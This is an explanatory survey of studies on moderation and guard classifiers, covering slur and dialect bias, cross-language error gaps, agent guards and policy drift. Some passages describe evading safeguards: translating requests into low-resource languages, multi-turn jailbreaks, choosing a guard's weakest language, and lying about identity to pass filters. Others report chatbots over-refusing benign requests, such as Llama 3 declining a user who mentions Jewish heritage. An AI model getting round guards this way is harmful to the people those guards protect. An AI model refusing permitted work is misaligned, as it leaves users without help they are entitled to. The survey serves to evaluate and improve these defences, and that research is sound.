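A reclaimed slur is harder to moderate than an identity word because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word), and had 21 members of the targeted groups annotate them. The annotators decided whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want it reported if the author didn't.

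The researchers compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 when not. Perspective's scores were therefore closer to people's judgments about outsiders, and were much too high for Black users' own use of the word. For the anti-gay slur, the gap was almost the same whichever author was assumed, and for the b-word, the scores fit judgments about insiders slightly better. This comparison assumes that Perspective's scores were calibrated, which they weren't for most collections of text, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

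*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) ran the same posts through newer systems, including Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's current moderation model and WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama Guard's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use within a group does neither, yet Llama Guard often flagged it, almost always as hate. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. But its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social-media posts, so the result may overstate how often it flags reclaimed uses in normal use.

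All the systems agreed poorly with the annotators' majority vote. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was close to zero or negative for nearly every system. The annotators also hardly agreed with each other on whether and how a use was reclaimed. Their agreement was between 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No classifier could agree closely with all of them, so some of the low scores are due to the annotators' disagreement rather than to faults in the systems.

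In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guards on neutral mentions of groups in sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Llama Guard flagged 38% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. MD-Judge flagged 48% and 33%, and Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%.

These are not false positive rates, because the sentences came from a pool that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, and some were flagged correctly. A simple list of sexual words flagged 77% of the transgender mentions and 49% of the cisgender ones, so part of the gap may come from pornographic pages. The same is probably true of the study's most striking result, that Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, since the list of sexual words flagged 99% of them.

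Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of the content that a guard had flagged. This suggests considerable over-blocking, but the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked whether to remove a text from training data, rather than whether a chatbot should discuss it.

The lesson about identity words and slurs also applies to guard classifiers, at least those that outsiders can test. For dialect, no published study appears to have tested current text guard classifiers on matched texts in African American English and standard English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audits a dialect penalty in the safety systems of image generators. The 2025 audit attributed 7% of OpenAI's false positives to dialect, but that figure can't replace a matched comparison because it depends on how much dialect the test data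 happened to contain.

Guard models might make fewer dialect errors, since many are language models trained on far more varied English than a classifier trained on a few thousand tweets. But the people or models that labeled their training examples may have repeated the errors of earlier labelers. The risk also depends on the policy. Dialect matters a great deal in detecting harassment, which depends on tone, but less in detecting bioweapons content, which depends mostly on topic. A test would be fairly easy to run, since paired texts in the two dialects already exist.

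### Bias elsewhere in the model

A chatbot can treat groups differently even if its guard classifier doesn't, because the model itself also refuses some requests. The evidence on these refusals is separate from the evidence on classifiers, and some of it is weaker than it first appears.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open-weight models on completing 2,219 sentences on sensitive topics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, and others hinted at it through dialect. Alibaba's Qwen model never refused. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, but it rarely refused prompts in African American English, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

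It is doubtful that African American English worked as a jailbreak, because Gemma also rarely refused standard English prompts that gave no identity. It produced 95 soft refusals for those prompts and 116 for African American English, against 630 when the user said he was Black. Stating the identity raised the number of refusals, and switching to dialect removed that statement. Nearly all of the refusals were soft, such as a request for the full prompt. Only 38 of 1,743 cited a policy or said outright that the model couldn't help. Something about the stated identity plainly changed the model's behavior, but the cause may have been confusion about the task rather than caution.

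*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a clearer case of over-refusal. When a user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and identity, Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't give an answer that might seem discriminatory.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied the opposite error. They adapted 800 requests for demeaning content from the WildGuardMix dataset and inserted each of 41 groups, which made 32,800 prompts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models, refused more often when the target was Jewish or Muslim than when it was Taoist, and more often for Mexicans than for Canadians or the French. Gemini and Llama also refused more often for transgender people than for men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. The groups that platform classifiers over-block often got the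 most protection on this test, which fits the idea that the models react to particular identity words.

Reward models could pass a dialect bias on to the language model they help train. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. When software translated the texts into African American English, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model preferred the refusal, but in the translated version it preferred the answer containing a PIN.

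The models were less accurate on the translated texts, but unnatural wording in the translations may explain part of the drop. In earlier work, people who checked the translation software's output rated its naturalness only 3 out of 5. All 17 reward models gave higher scores to standard English on the translated texts. On texts that people had written, 11 of the 17 gave standard English lower scores, though the effects were mostly small and those texts were not answers to any prompt.

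The bias can also enter earlier, when developers filter the text a language model will learn from. Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Platform classifiers' errors pass most directly into language models through this filtering. One of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested was trained on Jigsaw's data, and developers used it to clean a large public training set. Nobody can appeal to have the filtered text restored, as they could with a deleted post, and a developer would have to train the model again to include it.

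### Repairs and their costs

The most direct way to reduce over-flagging of identity words is to train the classifier on harmless sentences that contain them. OpenAI trained its moderation model on templates like those from 2018, and on a test built from such templates, false flags almost disappeared for most groups but remained for LGBT and straight people. The service also still over-flagged several groups in natural text. A model trained on templates learns that "gay" is not abusive in a short, simple sentence, but not how to handle an angry post that quotes a slur to object to it.

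Better annotation might help with dialect. Telling annotators a post's likely dialect costs little and made them less likely to label posts offensive in the 2019 experiment, though it might also lead some of them to excuse real abuse. Recruiting annotators from the group concerned is more expensive. Chance and colleagues paid 21 people $45 each to label 300 posts, or about $3 a post. At that price, labeling the 13,997 examples behind the first Llama Guard would cost about $44,000, and the 1.19 million behind Qwen3Guard would cost nearly $4 million. Agreement among those 21 annotators was also low, so a developer would still have to decide whose view of a reclaimed slur should count, or give the classifier the full range of opinions instead of one label.

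Many newer guards take a written policy, so a developer can also add an exception. Chance and Chang added one for reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed, a system that called every post reclaimed would score higher, at 0.74. The exception mainly made the model more lenient, so some real abuse would get through. This approach wasn't possible with Llama Guard and WildGuard in the test, because their output doesn't change with the prompt.

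Raising the threshold has the same drawback. In an invented example, 1,000 posts mention gay people and 100 of them are attacks. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless posts. At a higher threshold, it catches 75 attacks and wrongly flags 36 harmless posts. Gay users get 54 more of their posts published and see 15 more attacks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the attacks are, and the people affected may well disagree. A company could set a separate threshold for each group, but the classifier would first have to recognize which group a text is about, and it would miss the hints and code words that already cause the most trouble.

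A better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives. On the implicit posts in the 2025 audit, Amazon's service flagged fewer harmless posts than Microsoft's and missed less hate. But only lowering a given classifier's scores will nearly always help attackers as well as the people the change is meant for. Developers who report fewer false positives for a group should therefore report how many attacks on that group the classifier now misses. Proebsting and colleagues deliberately measured only false positives, so a filter that let everything through would show no errors in their audit.

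Language-model developers have tried a similar fix on the model itself, training or steering it away from toxic output. Mire and colleagues cite research, including Xu and colleagues (2021), that found these methods are often brittle.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest giving classifiers information about the sender, the receiver and the topic, which would address the cause more directly. Platforms already have some of this information. A guard layer would need data on whether a user is Black or gay to apply the rule for reclaimed slurs as the annotators did, and few people would want an AI company to keep that on file. Users could state their identity themselves, but anyone could lie about it to get a slur past the filter.

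A chatbot's safety classifier can often classify a request about offensive text without information about the user's identity, because users usually say what they want done with the text. Someone who pastes in a post full of slurs may be asking for help reporting it, translating it or writing more like it.

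## Errors across languages

A classifier can make far more mistakes in one language than in another. Social-media platforms ran into this problem with German, Hindi and Arabic, among others. Many developers of guard classifiers have since trained and tested them mainly in English, so they may be repeating the platforms' mistake.

### German, Hindi and Perspective

Perspective scores were not comparable across languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 for tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 for the rest. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder on Twitter, the researchers also machine-translated 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

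Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, which suggests that the English scores weren't lower because translation software left out swear words. When Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher.

In a sample of 10,000 vaccine tweets, a site that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would have deleted about ten times as many in German as in English translation. Across all the thresholds tested, the median increase in removals was about 430%, or more than five times as many. Yet the median gap between a tweet's German and English scores was only 0.085. Few tweets score near 0.7, so a modest upward shift can multiply the number that exceed it.

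Nobody outside Jigsaw could establish the cause. More than 10% of the German results fell on the same handful of exact scores, which suggests a fault in the model. The letters ä, ö and ü don't explain the pattern, because it also appeared in German tweets without them and did not appear in Swedish tweets. A shortage of training text is also an unlikely cause, because German is well represented online. Researchers who used Perspective to compare countries could have mistaken the fault for a real difference. For example, an earlier study of QAnon messages on Telegram had rated the German messages more toxic than the English ones.

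The best-known error with Hindi was the opposite, an insult that scored too low. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective scored a short sentence 0.97 when it opened with a strong English insult and 0.10 when it opened with the Hindi equivalent. The rest of the sentence was in English both times, as it often is when Indian users mix languages. The result therefore shows that the model had not learned a very common Hindi word, but it does not show how well the model handled sentences written entirely in Hindi.

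Perspective also over-flagged harmless words from India. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!" To find such words, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They put each word into 33 template sentences to see whether it raised the score, then asked people from that country how offensive it was. The group of words that included "muslim" and "feminist" raised scores, but Indian raters found it no more offensive than a group that hardly affected scores.

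The researchers had expected a similar group of words to be mostly harmless, but raters in Nigeria judged it slightly more offensive than the group that was supposed to contain the slurs. A developer in another country who tried to correct the classifier without asking Nigerians could easily have made it worse.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, and Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies on human rights.

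Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Its systems flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a significantly higher rate than Hebrew ones, partly for that reason and partly because its rules include legal obligations about designated terrorist organizations. BSR found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more violating posts left up in Hebrew. But both kinds of error occurred in both languages, as some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis stayed up and some Israelis had posts wrongly removed. BSR found no intentional bias but did find "various instances of unintentional bias", according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*.

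The review gives no error rates, because the internal data weren't reliable enough to publish. Meta also had no measure of the violations it missed, and nobody knew how common violations were among Israelis or Palestinians. So the review is good evidence that Meta made both kinds of mistake and had built its tools unevenly, but it doesn't show how large the difference in error rates was.

A wrongful removal could also put a strike on the user's account, which made the account's other posts harder to find. The strike stayed unless the user appealed. In a separate error, a contractor blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, after copying terms from a US government list that named the Al-Aqsa Brigade. The block hid posts with the hashtag from search results. No classifier was involved, but someone who knew the region would probably have caught the mistake.

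### Why some languages get worse moderation

One cause is a lack of training data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compares 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and finds that, on most of its measures, the gaps tend to be worse in languages with fewer resources. Developers can fill the gaps with translated English examples, but these won't include local words. For example, translating an English dataset would not produce "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, which Perspective scored at 0.18.

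Companies also treat a group of dialects as one language, a problem similar to the one with English dialects. BSR suggested two possible reasons for the wrongful removals in Arabic: the classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. It asked Meta to investigate both.

The remedy took more than three years. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024 it had launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but published no error rates from before or after the change. It said it had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. The ones it dropped included a proposal to track how common hate speech is against each protected group, which it said it lacked the resources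 to do.

A shortage of reviewers makes these problems worse. On peak days in May 2021, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta did not have enough Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle them. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. A shortage also affects later classifiers, because reviewers' decisions often supply the labels for training them and the sample for measuring their errors. A company with few Hebrew reviewers will find it hard to train a Hebrew classifier or to measure how much violating content it misses.

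Average recall can hide poor performance in languages that account for few violations. Suppose 95% of violations are in English, where a classifier catches 92%, and 5% are in other languages, where it catches 40%. Its overall recall is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 89%, even though it misses most violations outside English.

### Translating only the user's request

An agent's guard reads the user's request, the steps so far and the next action, then allows or blocks that action. Writing the same request in Turkish doesn't change how safe the action is, so it shouldn't change the guard's decision.

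Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested this with a benchmark called LinguaGuardBench. They took 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them labeled unsafe, from agents doing tasks such as banking and travel booking. The tasks had 58 different user instructions, and they translated only these instructions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The actions, tool results and labels stayed identical, so a disagreement about what counts as harmful couldn't explain a changed verdict.

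Random variation could still change a model's verdicts, so the researchers also ran a placebo that altered only the spaces in the instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under this placebo. To separate the effect of language from that of phrasing, they ran a second control with six English rewordings, including one with typing errors and one by a human writer.

The main measure, the adjusted rate, is the share of verdicts that change under translation minus the share that change under the placebo. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when requests were translated into Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo, so its adjusted rate is 10.5 percentage points.

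Nine of the 19 guards had fewer than 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and gave usable results. Their average adjusted rate was 1.5 points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic, so the effect grew as the languages became rarer in training data. Rewording the request in English had less effect, moving no general-purpose guard by more than 1.4 points.

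A changed verdict can be a correction or a mistake, so the error rates matter more than how often verdicts change. The table lists some of these error rates, with changes in percentage points.

| Guard (parameters) | Harmless steps blocked, English | Attacks caught, English | Change in harmless steps blocked, German / Amharic | Change in attacks caught, German / Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 97.7% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
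| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | 98.8% | −0.1 / not tested | −0.2 / not tested |
| Nemotron 3.5 (30 billion) | 33.8% | 97.7% | +4.7 / +5.0 | 0 / +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion) | 30.3% | 100% | +0.3 / +2.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Nemotron Nano (9 billion) | 17.2% | 54.0% | −0.7 / −1.4 | −3.1 / −7.4 |
| TS-Guard (7.6 billion) | 7.1% | 89.2% | +3.6 / +1.8 | −2.6 / +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent (7 billion) | 43.8% | 91.8% | −7.6 / −3.8 | −0.9 / +1.7 |

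Translation mostly made open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters block more harmless steps. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses in recall. Size is only a rough guide, though, since TS-Guard is small and also blocked more harmless steps in German.

The guards built specially for agents changed their verdicts most across languages, but they did not all get worse. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English. In every other language tested, it blocked fewer of them and caught about as many attacks. Its error rate in English was so high that almost any disturbance might have lowered it.

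For most of these guards, the errors in English are a bigger problem than the errors translation adds. Nemotron Nano missed 46% of the attacks in English, and translating them into Amharic added about 26 misses out of 352. A company could help its Amharic-speaking users far more by switching to a better guard than by tuning this one for Amharic. Translation matters more for a guard that works well in English. TS-Guard's false positive rate rose from 7.1% in English to 10.7% in German, so German speakers would get about 50% more false alarms than English speakers.

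A few instructions caused much of the increase in errors. TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps when the request for a highly rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, up from 12%. With only 58 instructions, a few unusual cases can shift an average, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because 39 of the 77 combinations of guard and language showed a significant change in at least one error rate, and chance alone would produce seven or eight.

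The size of the effect in real use is less certain. Some guards' verdicts changed more often when the agent's own notes repeated the request in English, so those guards may have been responding to the mismatch between the two languages. An agent with a Turkish user might write its notes in Turkish, which would remove the mismatch. No one on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those versions with two language models and by translating them back into English.

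### Why the frontier guards barely changed

Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in German, French or Turkish, and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed none in any of the five languages. GLM 5.2, the third frontier model, blocked harmless steps at a rate 1.1 points lower in French and was otherwise stable. One possible explanation is that the best models understand all these languages well enough.

One of the 19 guards casts doubt on that explanation. It was a copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash that never received the user's request, and it agreed with the normal version on all 3,660 verdicts in the original English. On this benchmark, the agent's steps evidently contained enough information for Gemini to spot an attack without using the request, so translating the request couldn't have affected its verdicts.

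In other tasks, the guard has to understand the user's request. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, for example, has to judge whether the user agreed to an action, so a guard doing that job for a user who writes in Amharic has to understand Amharic. LinguaGuardBench shows that frontier guards can recognize attacks planted in an agent's task whatever language the user writes in, but it doesn't show that they can tell what an Amharic-speaking user has authorized.

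### Guards for Southeast Asia and for single countries

A guard that screens requests to a chatbot has no agent's steps to check, so it has to handle the language of the request. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) used Google Translate to put English prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao, Burmese and Tagalog. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 59% of the harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages. For OpenAI's moderation service, the rate fell from 60% to 29%.

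The smaller Llama Guard 3, with about a billion parameters, caught 45% of the harmful prompts in both cases. But only 36% of its flags were correct over the whole test, which means it also flagged about 46% of the harmless prompts. It did no better than random guessing, so translation could not make it much worse. A developer who checked only whether recall was equal across languages would have approved the worst of these guards.

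Shan and Yang also built their own guard, SEALGuard, by training a language model made for the region on only 14,800 prompts, using two consumer graphics cards. It caught 97% of harmful and jailbreak prompts, compared with 15% for the original model, and 99% of its flags were correct.

SEALGuard would probably perform worse in use than in its tests. Its training and test prompts came from the same collections. All the harmless prompts came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from others, so the guard could have learned to recognize a dataset's style as well as harm. The prompts were also machine translated from English and contained none of the region's own slurs or code words.

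Some developers start from local speech instead. Singapore's government technology agency built LionGuard for Singlish, the local English that borrows from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. Bielik Guard is a similar guard for Polish. The insults that Perspective missed in India are a good argument for this approach, because a guard can learn a local word only from text that contains it.

However, locally made models are not necessarily better at judging content in the local language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) had 14 language models judge whether answers contained harmful content, much as a guard does when it screens output, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. For Claude Opus 4.5, agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.80 on the original English prompts and 0.65 on their Korean translations. Of the four Korean models, Kanana 2 scored 0.67 on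 the translations, about as well as the best foreign models, and the other three scored 0.60 or 0.61. Each figure is based on about 97 tasks, too few to rank the models precisely, but there is no sign of a general advantage for Korean models.

### Whether the gap has closed in the models

Translating a prompt used to be an easy way around language models' own safety training. According to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, about 83% of the Swahili jailbreak attempts in a 2024 study produced unsafe answers from a 2023 model.

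That gap has largely closed in frontier models. Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail, an older test that puts harmful requests to models in ten languages, on 13 newer models. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in the rarer languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the rarer languages. The rate of unsafe answers was higher in those languages by 2.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

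This replication tested language models, not the separate classifiers used to guard them. A company can't infer from it that its classifier will work in Swahili, because the classifier is usually a different and much smaller model. But the results for models and classifiers are similar, varying little between languages for the largest models and a lot for some small ones.

Models can also give safer answers in another language because translation weakens a jailbreak or because they over-block. In the main ROK-FORTRESS experiment, models gave less harmful answers to elaborate jailbreaks in Korean than in English. The testers had refined those jailbreaks against American models, and translation may have made them less effective. Some models also refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean, so part of the apparent safety was over-blocking. With short, direct requests, closed models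 still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean on average, but open models complied 6 points more often.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* cites Marx and Dunaiski (2026), who found that single harmful requests translated into low-resource languages now mostly fail to draw harmful answers. In the same languages, jailbreaks spread over several turns still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time. These rates don't show how much easier the attack is in those languages than in English.

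Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that safeguards were mostly a little weaker in other languages than in English, and at worst about 10–15% below the English level. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. On privacy, however, the models gave more unacceptable answers in English than in the best of the other languages.

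The exercise's method is more relevant to guards than its results. A third language model judged all the answers, and people then checked its verdicts. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common reason was that the model accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

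A shortage of data can't explain that order, since Japanese has far more text online than Swahili, which was not among the six. Each language had only a few annotators, so a stricter Japanese team might account for part of the gap. Whatever the reason, a developer who uses a language model to measure a guard's errors in Japanese may get the wrong figure and would need Japanese speakers to check it.

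### Reporting errors by language

Hartmann and colleagues argue that any successor to Perspective should be validated separately in every language it supports, with the results published wherever performance falls below a set level. European law already requires the largest platforms to report accuracy by language. The case for separate validation is stronger for guards, because an attacker can choose the language. Someone who wants help with a weapon can have software translate the request into whichever language the guard handles worst, so the guard's recall against that person is its lowest in any language, not its average. A user who writes only Amharic can't switch languages and is always subject to the guard's false positive rate in Amharic.

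Developers therefore need to report both error rates for each language, and reliable figures require a fair number of examples. In LinguaGuardBench, a 3-point drop in recall meant about 11 more missed attacks, and a test with 50 attacks per language could easily have failed to detect the drop. Checking translations and writing local examples costs money, so a developer with limited funds would do best to start with the languages its users write in, plus a few rare ones that an attacker might try.

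The platforms' lesson applies in full to small and open-weight guards, which many businesses run because they cost little. It also applies to OpenAI's moderation service, at least in the version that Shan and Yang tested. For frontier models used as guards, the measured effects are close to zero, but the tests covered only a few languages and used a benchmark where the strongest models could ignore the request. None of these tests covered Anthropic's classifiers.

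Companies that own a frontier model still have reason to check for errors across languages, because many of them put a small first screen in front of the larger model. If that screen gives a harmful request in Swahili a low score, the request never reaches the larger model, however well that model handles Swahili.

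## Changing rules and silently changing classifiers

An error rate measures how a classifier performed when it was tested. If the rules, the classifier or its users change afterward, the classifier's decisions can increasingly differ from what the rules require, which is called policy drift.

A site's classifier gave a score of 0.72 for insult to a comment saying that only an idiot would believe an article. Four kinds of change can make that score misleading. The site may decide to allow mild insults while its classifier still flags them. The vendor may retrain the classifier, so that the same comment scores 0.45 the next morning. Readers may start using a new insult that the classifier has never seen. Or a researcher may use the insult score to measure hostility in parliament, although the classifier wasn't built for that purpose. A company needs to know which change it is dealing with so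 that it can respond correctly, for example by collecting new labels for a new rule or testing the classifier again for a new use.

### When the rule changes

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025), the new version explicitly lets users allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation and drops every mention of offline violence. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reports that the rules also let users call ethnic groups "filth" and refer to a transgender person as "it".

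Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. Its automated systems kept looking for illegal content and severe violations, but the company planned to rely more on users' reports for milder ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. By the end of March, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

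The digital-rights group SMEX objected that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. A platform that removes half as many posts at the same error rate makes half as many mistakes, even if its classifiers are no better. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. Meta had estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, which implies a precision of 80–90%. By mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. That is a smaller improvement than the 75% cut in mistakes suggests. The comparison is rough, because the 75% figure covers only the United States and the later precision figures are global.

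Meta also reported that the prevalence of most violations hardly changed in early 2025. The exceptions on Facebook were bullying, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent content, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the rise in violent content to its work to reduce mistakes, so reducing over-blocking led to some additional under-blocking.

Hate speech is harder to judge. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a jump in racist and gendered abuse of American lawmakers after the change. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both statements could be true, because prevalence includes only content that the current rule forbids.

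Suppose that out of 100,000 views, 50 are of posts forbidden by both the old and new rules, and 20 are of posts forbidden only by the old one. Prevalence is 0.07% under the old rule and 0.05% under the new one. If views of the newly permitted posts then triple to 60, the platform still reports 0.05%, but prevalence under the old rule rises to 0.11%. To show what a rule change did, a platform would have to label the same sample under both rules. The new definition can't explain everything the group found, though. The group also counted a surge in comments inciting violence against President Trump, and it accused platforms of no longer enforcing their own rules against threats.

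Measurements can drift even when the rule stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes reported increases in nudity, violent content and bullying largely to changes in how Meta trained its reviewers, which affected how they labeled the samples. Meta has since begun using AI tools to measure prevalence, which may change the figures again.

Old decisions can also stay in force after a platform drops the rule behind them. Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not enforcing "policies that no longer exist".

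### When the vendor retrains the classifier

The best evidence on retraining comes from Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a test collection whose published Perspective scores dated from 2020 or earlier. Its creators had chosen 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

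The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the cutoff for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% drop, though the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, about 5,000 still did. A site that removed everything scoring 0.75 or more would have removed about a fifth as many of these sentences as before, without changing its settings.

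The new scores may have been better. Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to reduce its biases, and a model that no longer penalizes the word "gay" will give lower scores to comments that contain it. Researchers had been comparing old scores with new ones, and the differences show that the two sets are not comparable, though not which is more accurate.

This happened with HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM kept the toxicity score each model got when it joined, so different versions of Perspective had scored older and newer models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24, because a model's rank also depends on the other models' scores. An older OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd after its measured share of toxic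 answers fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The top of the ranking, where the least toxic models were, hardly changed.

Research on making models less toxic had a similar problem. Researchers often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers and run only their own model's output through Perspective. If Perspective has become more lenient since then, the new method looks better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text produced with one method, UDDIA, from a paper that a major conference had accepted only a couple of months earlier. Its expected maximum toxicity (the worst score among 25 answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, a drop that a reader could easily have mistaken for progress.

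Jigsaw announced changes on a mailing list but warned that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop for UDDIA. They advise researchers to publish the scored text with the date of scoring. They also advise benchmark maintainers to keep a small control set and rescore every model if the control set's scores change.

### When the language or the use changes

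A classifier's recall falls even if nobody changes the rule or the classifier, because people find new slurs and code words. Enforcement can also lower recall. In a threat report, Meta (2026) observes that sustained action against scam compounds in Southeast Asia coincided with signs that the operations were moving to other countries rather than disappearing. After such a move, a classifier that had learned the operations' old habits may flag less, and the company could mistake the drop for success. To tell the difference, it needs people to label fresh samples, including items that the classifier let through.

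A change of use is harder for the vendor to notice because it happens outside the company. When researchers took Perspective from comment sections to congressional tweets and language-model safety, few tested it again for the new purpose, partly because so many others had already used it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective became the standard because researchers were used to it and wanted comparable results, and that it remained the standard after its faults were well known. Its users therefore depended on one company's decisions. They could not choose which version to use, and once Perspective closes they will be unable to rescore anything with it.

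The obvious replacements for Perspective solve only part of this problem. Users can keep a copy of Detoxify, an open classifier, but it was trained on Jigsaw's labels and covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has a fixed list of 13 categories, and its name stays "omni-moderation-latest" even if OpenAI changes the model behind it. Hartmann and colleagues see the same conditions there that made researchers dependent on Perspective.

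### The same changes in guard layers

Guard classifiers can drift in all four ways. When a business uses one over the internet under a name like "latest", the provider can retrain it without the business knowing. Three of the five commercial moderation services in Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit gave no date for the underlying model.

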